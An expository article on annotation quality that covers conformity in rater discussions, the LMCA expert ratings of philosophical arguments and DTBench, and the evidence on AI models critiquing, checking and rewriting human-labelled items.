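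Bad arguments can persuade people. In an early version of *MicroTalk*, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some of the counterarguments themselves. Workers changed 46 per cent of their answers after reading these, compared with 20 per cent after reading other workers' arguments. The proportion of changes that led to the correct answer did not differ significantly. Final accuracy was 80 per cent with the researchers' arguments and 71 per cent with the workers', but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08).

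The workers saw only that someone disagreed, so this experiment shows how persuasive experts' writing can be, not how people respond to seniority. A known senior colleague might have more influence. The closest evidence of deference is the chess annotators' shift towards the reference labels, though some of them may have shifted because they understood their mistakes.

An early suggestion can also act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough from. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled videos with or without labels already filled in by an AI system. The suggestions made people's labels more alike without reducing their match with a consensus baseline. The paper's interpretation is that the suggestions reduced random noise. That may be right, but they could also have led people towards a mistake the consensus shares, which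 a comparison with the consensus wouldn't detect.

Conformity also removes the independence that makes voting work. Three independent annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time are unanimous on only 37 per cent of items, but their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If two of them always copy the first to speak, they are unanimous on every item but right only 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw only the final labels would think the second group was much more reliable.

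### Safeguards

The most important safeguard, already used in calibration rounds, is for everyone to submit a rating with written reasons before seeing anyone else's. The organiser can then start the discussion without revealing who gave which rating or how many people are on each side. If the raters have to meet in person, the most senior should speak last.

Written reasons let other people check an argument instead of judging it by how confident its author sounds. In pilots for *Cicero*, arguments that referred to the guidelines were more convincing, so *Cicero* gave each rule a short name that workers could cite. Citing these names did not make a discussion significantly more likely to reach the correct answer, though, so the other raters still have to check that the rule applies.

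A project can also forbid raters to change a score just because they are outnumbered. Raters who change a score should have to name the fact, rule or step in an argument that changed their mind. The size of the majority is evidence, but the original ratings already show it. If raters also defer to the majority, the same evidence is counted twice.

This rule works only if a discussion is allowed to end without agreement. As Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out, earlier research on deliberation mostly assumed that every disagreement could be resolved, but those that come from different values or an ambiguous item can't be.

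The project should keep the ratings from before and after discussion. Comparing them shows who changed their mind and in which direction. For philosophical arguments, which have no answer key, the comparison can show how far discussion moved the scores but not whether it improved them. If the discussion includes some gold items, the organiser can also count how many changes were corrections and how many were new mistakes. If the senior rater's original score wins 90 per cent of disputes but was right on only half of the disputed gold items, the others are probably deferring to seniority, and the project would do better to use their original ratings.

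## A worked example: expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of expert ratings of philosophical arguments, using many of the safeguards that matter most when there is no answer key. Raters scored arguments alone, discussed their disagreements for hours, and kept their scores from before and after the discussion. The main rater also double-checked many of her scores before any discussion. Researchers can therefore compare rechecking by the same person with group discussion as ways of improving a rating.

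The detailed validation results are in a draft paper dated September 2025, which the team posted in July 2026. The August 2026 release of the dataset is larger and uses a different score for AI models.

| | Draft | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| How the team scores AI models | Size of the gaps between ratings, or errors in ranking | Correlation with the human ratings |

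### Why rate critiques instead of conclusions

LMCA covers conceptual questions, which have no answer that anyone can realistically look up and no accepted method for settling them. It relies on the fact that people can agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. For example, people who disagree about whether God exists may still agree that a particular proof of God's existence is circular. As Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues explain in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), rating arguments avoids some of the difficulty of verifying the conclusions.

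Each item pairs a position text with a critique that tries to refute it. Position texts range from one line to many pages and cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The team adapted 24 of them from two collections of competitive debates and based a few on questions from an American law school admission test. People wrote some critiques and AI models wrote others. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the team filtered the AI-written critiques with AI judges before adding them. As a result, the dataset probably contains slightly more bad critiques that look good to an AI judge than an unfiltered sample would.

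Raters sometimes have to judge the conclusion itself in order to rate a critique. If a position rests entirely on the existence of God and the critic simply denies that God exists, the rater has to take a view on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that it caused far less disagreement than differing interpretations of the texts.

### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Suppose a position text addresses the old philosophical problem of getting from "is" to "ought" by arguing that moral conclusions can follow from facts alone. It reads: "People ought to do what makes them happy. Helping others makes people happy. So people ought to help others, and an 'ought' follows from an 'is'."

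One critic replies that helping others sometimes makes people miserable. Another points out that the first sentence already contains an "ought", so the conclusion doesn't follow from facts alone. The scores in this table are invented, but they follow the LMCA rubric.

| Score | What the rater decides | Helping can make people miserable | The first sentence contains an "ought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | 0.1 | 1 |
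| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Can a reader work out what the critic means? | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing? | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Does the critic stick to one point? | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | 0.1 | 0.95 |

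The failed critique is true, clear and concise. It fails because the author could replace happiness with something that helping others always produces, without making the argument any stronger or weaker. If raters had given only a single quality score, one who was impressed by the critique's accuracy might have given it a 0.6, and nobody could have told the reason from the score.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, which is 0.07 for the failed critique and 0.95 for the successful one. The product is more reliable than either score alone. Suppose a critic objects that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an "extremely important" test that is actually trivial. One rater may decide that the critic barely damaged a central claim, while another may decide that the critic completely refuted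 a claim that didn't matter. Both have understood the critique equally well and their products will be similar, so the team doesn't try to settle disagreements about whether a low product should come from low centrality or low strength.

The rubric has rules for many other cases that would otherwise divide raters. Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength, so a critic of dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate) gets no credit for reporting that most philosophers reject it. Adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one, the critique should score very low. Raters also have to ignore whether they already knew an objection and judge how much it would change the mind of someone who had never thought of it.

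### How the team rated the critiques

Rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques. Three colleagues, Oesterheld, Alex Kastner and Chi Nguyen, each rated more than 100 of the same critiques as a check. All raters gave their initial scores without seeing anyone else's. When two people's scores differed widely, they usually discussed the critique, and the dataset includes the scores from before and after the discussion.

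The most thorough check used a validation set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper and her three colleagues rated all 52. Lukas Gloor also rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. The group then discussed the results for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Raters were told to change a score only for a reason that concerned the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

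To compare two sets of ratings, the team uses a weighted average of the gaps between them:

- The gap in the overall score counts for half.
- The gap in centrality times strength counts for a fifth.
- Clarity and correctness count for a tenth each.
- Dead weight and single issue count for a twentieth each.

Unclear critiques are an exception. If the human reference score for clarity is below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, weighted equally, because a rater who can't tell what a critic means can't reliably score the rest.

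Suppose the reference scores for a clear critique are 0.35 overall, 0.30 for centrality times strength, 0.34 for correctness and 1 for clarity. A second rater gives 0.78, 0.83, 0.95 and 0.86, and the two agree on everything else. The rating gap is

0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.40

which is very large. Outside comparisons like this one, the average gap between two LMCA raters is much smaller.

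| Rater compared with Cooper's first ratings | Critiques | Average rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 |

The team had good reason not to use the more familiar average squared difference between scores. Most critiques in the dataset are weak, and the average overall score is a little over 0.3. A model that gave every critique that score without reading it would have had a lower squared error than all but a few of the best AI models of 2025. The weighted gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge who knows that most critiques are weak still has an advantage.

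### Double-checking compared with discussion

The table shows how far ratings in the validation set were from the final average, which is the average of everyone's scores after the discussions.

| Ratings | Average gap from the final average |
|---|---|
| All raters, initial ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| All raters, final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, initial ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after double-checking alone | 0.077 |

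Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before the discussions and before seeing anyone else's scores, and her gap fell by 0.046. By the end of the discussions, her gap must have been between 0.058 and 0.069, like everyone else's, so double-checking accounted for roughly 70 to 85 per cent of her total improvement.

Having raters review their own ratings also took much less time than discussion. If four to six people attended seven to eight hours of meetings, the discussions took 28 to 48 hours of working time, or about 30 to 55 minutes per critique. One person would normally need less time than that for a second look. If a project has time for only one of the two, this difference is a reason to ask raters to review their own ratings and to save discussion for the critiques on which they still disagree widely.

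The comparison is less reliable, though, because the raters worked under different conditions. Cooper had rated many of these critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, and she didn't know which ones belonged to the validation set. The other raters usually knew they were rating validation items, and rated them at about the same time as one another. Some of Cooper's improvement may therefore have come from applying the latest rubric rather than from catching mistakes. The others may also have taken more care than usual the first time, leaving fewer mistakes to correct when they looked again.

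Cooper could also see ratings from the best AI judges while double-checking. She felt they helped little compared with simply looking again, but nobody tested this by having her check some critiques without them. An AI judge that makes errors in one direction could also bias a human rater in that direction. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), five people and Anthropic's Claude Opus judged whether 60 counterexamples to philosophical definitions were valid. The people and the AI disagreed on 108 of 300 judgements, and in 96 of those the AI accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

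Discussion may have been useful in ways that these gaps don't measure. For example, large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had only estimated by eye what proportion of a critique was true, and such disagreements were usually easy to resolve. The discussions also showed the team which parts of the rubric needed work. A rater working alone could have found the poor estimates, but would have been less likely to notice that the rubric could be read in two ways, since each reader tends to see only one.

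### What the raters disagreed about

Large initial disagreements arose most often because raters read the texts differently or disagreed about how much detail a critic has to supply. One position text was an essay by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Raters disagreed about whether its main conclusion was that the subject still matters even to people with a certain practical outlook, or whether this was only one of several conclusions. An objection to that outlook is much more central on some readings than on others.

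Vague critiques caused a related problem. If a critic only hints at an objection that a rater already knows to be good, the rater may fill in the missing steps without noticing. AI-written critiques were particularly hard to rate because some made a correct point and then gave an example showing that the model had not understood it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved.

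Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. The critic replies with a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find such views attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. A rater who judges the reply by its initial appeal will score it higher than one who takes the objections into account. The team generally tried to balance the two approaches, but its members didn't always agree on how.

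By the end of the discussions, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to differences of at most 0.3 between any two raters. That is still a fairly wide margin, because under the rubric a critique scored 0.5 poses a significant problem for the position, while one scored 0.2 comes much closer to posing none. Cooper and colleagues found that for strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, differences smaller than 0.3 occasionally seemed to have no concrete reason. Differences near the ends of the scale were easier to explain.

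Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's readings of the text implausible. The overall scores for the critiques in the other two were:

| Subject of the position | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether poverty restricts freedom | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Whether to enforce ethnic quotas in housing | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

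The first position is that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic imagines two people without legs. One was born that way, and a government removed the other's legs at birth. Both live with the same limits, so the critic finds it strange to call only the second person unfree. The example refutes the position only if the reader shares this intuition. Cooper scored the critique's strength at 0.30, and the others scored it between 0.70 and 0.83. Disputes over intuitions are especially awkward for LMCA because, as the team notes, people's intuitions are often tied to the conclusions they already accept.

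In the housing case, the author wants the government to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Under the rubric, an objection scores low if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously already know it and could accept it without giving anything up. Someone who proposes compulsory relocation has presumably noticed that it overrides people's choices. But the author never mentions those choices, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the critic has found a serious omission. The raters disagreed about how much of the objection was priced in.

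Cooper and colleagues also report one critique on which raters held opposite views about whether the conclusion was right but largely agreed about the critique's strength. This fits the idea behind the dataset, but a single case is weak evidence. To test the idea directly, the team could ask each rater how likely every position is to be true, then compare agreement about the positions with agreement about the critiques. It could also test whether raters give higher scores to critics whose conclusions they share. If they do, much of the agreement may come from raters having similar views.

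### How far the agreement figures can be trusted

The final average includes each rater's own final scores, so everyone looks closer to it than they would to an independent standard. If four people rate a critique, a rater's distance from the average of all four is three-quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. With six raters, the fraction is five-sixths. Correcting for this raises the final gaps from 0.058–0.069 to roughly 0.07–0.09. That is still a clear improvement on the gaps of 0.14–0.16 between Cooper and her colleagues in the wider dataset, but those gaps are between individual ratings, which are noisier than averages, and the raters hadn't just spent hours discussing them.

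As in the chess and medical projects, closer agreement after discussion doesn't show that the scores improved, because the raters may have followed the most confident person. The initial ratings give some reassurance that they didn't. If two raters make independent errors of similar size, the average gap between them should be about 1.4 times each rater's average error. The gaps of 0.139 to 0.159 between pairs of raters would then mean individual errors of about 0.10 to 0.11. In the validation set, the raters' initial scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, roughly as expected if that average was close to the centre of their independent judgements. If one person had pulled the group away from that centre, the differences would probably have been larger. The calculation is rough, and the two sets of figures are not fully independent because the pairwise comparisons include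 the validation critiques.

None of this can detect a bias that the raters shared from the start. The four main raters work on the same questions at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and helped develop the dataset. They may all favour arguments that use probabilities, for example, or accept thought experiments too readily. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Philosophers from a different tradition could rate the 52 critiques without seeing the existing scores, first without the rubric and then after studying it. If they agreed with the team only after studying the rubric, the agreement would come from the rubric rather than from a shared sense of what makes a good argument.

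Most labels also depend on Cooper alone. In the draft, the three colleagues all rated the whole validation set, so their checks could cover at most 335 of the 951 critiques. About two-thirds had no rating except Cooper's. The final averages in the validation set are weak evidence of the quality of these labels. Cooper's initial gap of 0.123 is a better guide, although she has since revised some of her other ratings too.

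The freedom example shows how much a single rater can matter. The average of the four overall scores is 0.63, but if only Cooper had rated the critique, its label would be 0.35. An AI judge that gave it 0.70, as two of the human experts did, would then seem to have made a serious mistake.

Better labels also made the best AI model look more accurate. In the validation set, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the team wrote the draft, had an average gap of 0.206 from Cooper's first ratings but only 0.169 from the final average. At least some of its apparent errors were probably noise in the ratings. Any model compared with one person's first ratings can look less accurate than it is for the same reason.

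The ranking of critiques seems more stable than the exact scores. The team also measured how often a rater reversed the order of two critiques of the same position, penalising each reversal by the difference between their reference scores, so reversing critiques that deserve 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. On this measure, the raters' initial scores had an average error between 0.007 and 0.024 in the validation set, while random scores had an error of 0.173 on a larger part of the dataset. Cooper and colleagues advise treating these results with great caution because the sample is small and the 0.024 figure has a margin of error of 0.023.

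### The larger release and its ceiling

For the August 2026 release, Cooper and colleagues added 118 positions and 510 critiques. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Oesterheld rated those 16. The team had planned to collect more second ratings, and the total rose to 2,140 ratings, but more than half of the critiques still have only one.

The new score is simpler than the weighted gap. Epoch AI describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the human experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A constant difference between the two sets of ratings doesn't affect their correlation, so a model no longer benefits from knowing that most critiques in the dataset are weak.

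Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would score about 85. If every critique had one rating, that score would correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between two raters under the ceiling formula from classical test theory. The estimate treats disagreement between raters as random noise, but some of it may come from stable personal standards. For instance, Cooper might consistently demand more from thought experiments than her colleagues do.

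A model can learn a rater's consistent personal preferences. Suppose that 72 per cent of the variation in Cooper's scores reflects what all the raters value, 14 per cent reflects her own consistent preferences, and the remaining 14 per cent is random. A model that judged only by the shared standard would reach a correlation with her scores of √0.72, or about 0.85. A model that also learned her preferences could reach √0.86, or about 0.93, without being any better at judging arguments. A judge model trained on LMCA ratings, such as the one in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, might owe part of its improvement to learning raters' personal preferences.

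The team could estimate this effect by having Cooper rate a random sample of old critiques again after several months. If her new scores matched her old ones much more closely than other people's scores did, personal standards would explain much of the disagreement. The dataset includes some repeat ratings by the same person, but they are not a random sample, because raters made some of them after an AI judge had strongly disagreed.

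Other limitations come from the rubric. Cooper and colleagues want clearer guidance on background knowledge, and a better way for raters to mark a critique as clearly unsatisfactory when it is too vague for them to estimate its strength. They also recommend using positions that only a detailed critique can refute, because raters can easily read a simple, obvious point into a vague critique.

### DTBench, where the questions have answers

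The same team built DTBench, a dataset of decision-theory questions, using a much simpler process. The questions are about Newcomb-like problems, in which a person's choice is evidence about what someone or something similar will do. In the original problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to take one box or both, but a question about such a case can still have a correct answer, for example if it asks what a particular theory recommends.

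DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper independently validated them all. Epoch AI reports that random guessing would get 40 per cent of the 407 questions right, and that the team believes the best achievable score is at or close to 100 per cent.

On its own, validation by a single expert would be weak support for such a high ceiling in a new set of difficult questions, since the flaws in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam survived review by more people. But AI models now provide a further check. Claude Fable 5 chose the official answer to 98 per cent of the questions, all but about eight. Unless the model made some of the same mistakes as the experts, at most about eight official answers are wrong.

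LMCA has no similar check. A model that matches a rating of 0.35 may have judged the argument well or may have learned what Cooper tends to think. Separating the attitude questions from the rest also keeps real philosophical disputes out of DTBench's score. The attitude questions are still useful for comparing models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used DTBench to see whether training models to avoid risk also changed their approach to decisions. All four models became somewhat less likely to agree with evidential decision theory, the view that people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world.

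Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA and DTBench with a third dataset, ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model assigns a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, it shouldn't assign a 40 per cent chance to that claim and another both being true. Spotting this mistake doesn't require knowing the real probability. AI models generated nearly 14,000 such tests, and an automated process checked them, but the team counts only the 567 that its own members also checked and approved. Consistency is a limited standard, since a consistent model can still be wrong. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the combined index and the other two datasets 20 per cent each, so the index depends mainly on the human ratings.

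## AI models as critics of human annotations

Expert criticism is slow and expensive, so some projects have AI models do part of it. A model can point out possible flaws to a reviewer, check finished items on its own, or rewrite items that seem faulty. The chemist's question about 2,3-dibromobutane, with its wrong answer of 4, shows how these jobs differ.

| Job | What the model does | What a person still decides |
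|---|---|---|
| Pointing out flaws | Warns the reviewer that the molecule is symmetrical, so the count may be too high | Whether the objection is right, and how serious it is |
| Checking finished items | Attempts every question and lists those where its answer differs from the key | Which flags justify a change, and whether to look at unflagged questions too |
| Rewriting | Changes the answer to 3 and clarifies the wording | Whether the new version is correct and still tests the same knowledge |

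The automated review at Leipzig did the second job, and the authors decided what to change.

### Early experiments with AI critiques

In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw eight AI critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

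| | Alone | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries in which annotators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that annotators found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first two rows don't show that the annotators became better judges, because someone who accepted every AI criticism would also find more flaws and give lower ratings. The other two rows are stronger evidence because they come from summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw, and the same writers later judged which criticisms were valid.

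Annotators made more criticisms, both valid and invalid, but the share that were valid barely changed. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the extra criticisms concerned minor flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a model called CriticGPT on computer code. To train it, contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques caught it.

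In the main comparison in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), experienced programmers reviewed code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60.4 per cent of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones 62.8 per cent of the time. Working with CriticGPT made people's reviews more thorough, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Invented bugs and trivial complaints were rarest in reviews by people alone, more common in assisted reviews and most common in CriticGPT's own. According to the paper, annotators sometimes mislabelled an answer after seeing an invented problem.

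CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped people notice faults, because CriticGPT had selected answers that were more likely to be faulty.

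In the paper's most direct test of accuracy, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard programming problem without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly help them choose correctly, so finding more flaws doesn't always lead to a better final judgement.

### Checking finished items

Models have improved greatly since then. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting something important. The best of 11 AI systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

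Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, most of which did not concern a planted error. Some of these may have identified real faults in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. An expert who spent five minutes on each comment would need about 43 hours to assess them all. Pooling the 11 systems would add to this work, since they made 3,641 comments in total, including any duplicates. The test had no human reviewers for comparison. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions.

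*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on false alarms. It compares AI and human judgements of whether multiple-choice questions broke any of 19 writing rules, such as having only one correct answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best judges. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

| | Questions from AI tests | Questions from student exams |
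|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI judge | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no flaw" | 74% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa with human labels | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Share of the judge's flags that were false alarms | about 35% | about 70% |

The judge seems more accurate on the exam questions only because flaws there are rare. Most of its flags on these questions were wrong, so a project that automatically deleted every flagged question would lose many good ones. Balepur and colleagues intend the tool to send questions to human reviewers or mark them for removal.

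Having models answer questions without seeing the key has a different weakness, which is that it can miss most of the flawed questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a study that flagged pharmacology questions when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The reported rates imply that this method caught 6 of 17 flawed cases and raised 5 false alarms among 70 sound ones. Because about half the flags were right, the short list of flagged questions is well worth an expert's time, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a question is sound.

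### Learning one annotator's standard

When annotators apply different standards, a model's instructions need to specify whose standard to use. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts these instructions to a particular annotator without retraining the model. The model labels items that the annotator has already labelled, and the system turns the model's mistakes into general rules and adds them to the instructions. The annotator can read and edit these rules.

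Two experts labelled messages that people sent to AI companions, but they agreed on how intimate a message was only 34.8 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues adapted the instructions to each expert and tested both versions on 35 new messages.

| Instructions adapted to | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Expert B | 51.4% | 71.4% |

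Each version reflected something particular to one expert. If the rules had only made the rubric clearer, both versions should have agreed about equally well with each expert. Across four kinds of label, adaptation raised average agreement by 13.0 points for expert A and 7.4 points for expert B.

Such a model could check consistency by flagging labels that seem to break an annotator's own usual rules, so that the annotator can review them. The experiment did not test this with working annotators. At 75 per cent agreement, the model would flag a quarter of the labels, and many of those flags would be its own mistakes. It also cannot determine which expert has the better standard. A model that imitates an annotator will reproduce that person's biases along with their judgement.

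### When the model rewrites the item

Rewriting is the riskiest task to give a model, because the model can remove one flaw and add another. Balepur and colleagues had three models revise questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether AI models repeat common falsehoods, using a list of flaws that their tool had detected. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent. But the tool found new flaws in 56 per cent of the questions that GPT-5.2 revised, 62 per cent of those from a Qwen model and 68 per cent of those from Claude Sonnet. Some of these new flaws are probably false alarms, because the assessments were automated.

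AI-written answer options can also make a test harder because some options meant to be wrong are correct. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and includes extra wrong options written by language models. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option, which means the same thing. The tool estimated that the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10 per cent in MMLU to 22 per cent in MMLU-Pro. Lower scores on MMLU-Pro are therefore partly due to faulty questions.

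A well-written revision may no longer test what the original question did. Moore and Diana describe a small study in which experts judged 17 of 20 AI-revised economics questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. A reviewer who saw only the new version could easily miss the change, so reviewers need to compare both versions. As with any other revision, an expert should also attempt the new version blind.

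### Annotators who pass off AI work as their own

A project can also use AI critics without knowing it, if annotators paste items into a chatbot and submit its answers as their own. This is hard to measure because annotators have a reason to hide it, and a chatbot's choice of "A" looks the same as a person's. In the 2022 experiment, annotators made further edits to only 15.3 per cent of the AI critiques they adopted. This shows how readily people accept AI text when a project allows it, but not how many would use a chatbot against the rules.

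Annotators who secretly copy the same chatbot can make the data look better, because they agree more often without being more accurate, just as raters do when they copy a colleague. The copied labels may also share a bias, such as Claude's leniency in *The Counterexample Game*.

Written explanations used to offer some protection against careless annotation. In Nangia and colleagues' trial, many justifications were near-copies, which made careless work easy to spot, but a chatbot can write a different, plausible explanation for every item.

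A better way to detect annotators who copy chatbot answers is to include gold items that popular chatbots get wrong. On 20 such items, an independent annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time will average 14 correct answers, while someone who always copies will get almost none. Occasional copying is much harder to detect, and such items become harder to find as chatbots improve.

Projects can reduce annotators' temptation to use AI by paying them for their time instead of per item, and by having them do some of the work in supervised sessions. Projects can also allow AI help for certain steps and have annotators record when they used it, so that researchers would at least know which labels were made without it.

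### Raters who drift towards the model

Honest annotators can also lose their independence if they see a model's opinion before forming their own. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI assistance on subjective tasks shifted people's labels towards the model's suggestions. The 2025 study of video labelling found that AI suggestions made people's labels more alike but did not move them further from the consensus.

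Evidence from question writing is less reassuring. Moore and Diana discuss a 2026 study by Menze and colleagues in which 19 teachers produced 152 questions. When teachers had AI support, their questions had more flaws and they interacted less with the material. Menze and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. Moore and Diana are more cautious, because the tasks came in a fixed order, teachers chose whether to edit, and imperfect automated checks counted the flaws.

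Drift towards the model's answers is especially harmful when developers use the human labels to test the same model. Suppose a model and a rater are each right on 80 per cent of two-option items and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68 per cent of items. If the rater sees the model's answer first and accepts it on 30 per cent of items, agreement rises to about 78 per cent, so the model seems to have improved by about ten points although it has not changed.

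McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics could introduce consistent biases into training labels even as they remove some human biases. Reidsma and Carletta showed in a simulation how damaging consistent errors can be.

A project can measure how far raters drift towards the AI's suggestions by hiding them from a random half of the raters and planting some wrong ones for the rest. If raters get 80 per cent of the planted items right without suggestions and 68 per cent right with the wrong ones, the wrong suggestions are misleading them on about 12 per cent of those items. Raters' own impressions, such as the main LMCA rater's view that AI ratings had helped her little, are a poor substitute for this test.

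### Which criticism to hand over

The case for AI critics is strongest when a person can check an objection much faster than they could have found it. This is often true of mathematics, code and factual questions. A chemist who is told that a molecule is symmetrical can confirm it in a minute. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found faults that expert reviewers had missed. AI criticism is also cheap, with Litvak's best system costing about 30 cents per paper. When objections are this easy to check, a model could reasonably replace the first human reading if an expert confirms any change and checks a random sample of unflagged items.

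Models can probably handle simple checks of form, such as finding duplicates, with little supervision. They are less dependable at noticing missing information or deciding whether a second answer is defensible. For these tasks, a model's list of possible problems is useful, but an expert should attempt the question before reading the list.

A model can't replace the human verdict in a preference dataset, because the dataset is supposed to record what people prefer. The model can still point out factual errors. An annotator may choose one of two answers for its clear style without knowing that it contains a false claim about medicine. A project could collect the annotator's first choice, show them the model's factual objection, and then ask them to choose again. Both the unaided and the informed choice are worth keeping.

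AI critiques need the most caution when people are rating philosophical arguments, because there is no answer key to check them against and few people are qualified to notice a critique that is persuasive but mistaken. A model may still spot a gap in the reasoning that a tired rater has missed, so raters should score each argument first and then read the AI critique. If the project will use the scores to evaluate AI judges, people should also rate some of the arguments without any AI help.

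## Disagreements that training should not remove

Annotators can disagree even after reading both replies carefully and understanding the instructions. Suppose ten annotators judge which of two replies is kinder to a user whose business has just failed. One offers sympathy, and the other explains frankly what went wrong. Six choose the sympathetic reply, and four choose the frank one.

The project could end this disagreement by adding a rule that the kinder reply is the one that acknowledges the user's feelings first. After some training, all ten annotators would choose the sympathetic reply, and agreement between pairs of annotators would rise from 47 to 100 per cent. But the votes would show only that the annotators can apply the rule, and nobody using the dataset later could tell that four of the ten find frankness kinder.

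A reward model would also learn a different score gap from the original six-to-four votes than from unanimous ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit to the original votes gives the sympathetic reply a 60 per cent chance of winning, a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. When the votes are unanimous, a bigger lead always lowers the penalty, so training keeps widening the gap. Taking the majority vote has the same effect, because it records the six-to-four split as a simple win.

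### Causes of a split vote

Whether a project should try to remove a disagreement depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | What can properly reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator doesn't read the second reply | Screening, gold items, fair pay for the time |
| Unclear rubric | Some annotators judge the tone, others how much the reply would help | A clearer definition and a calibration round |
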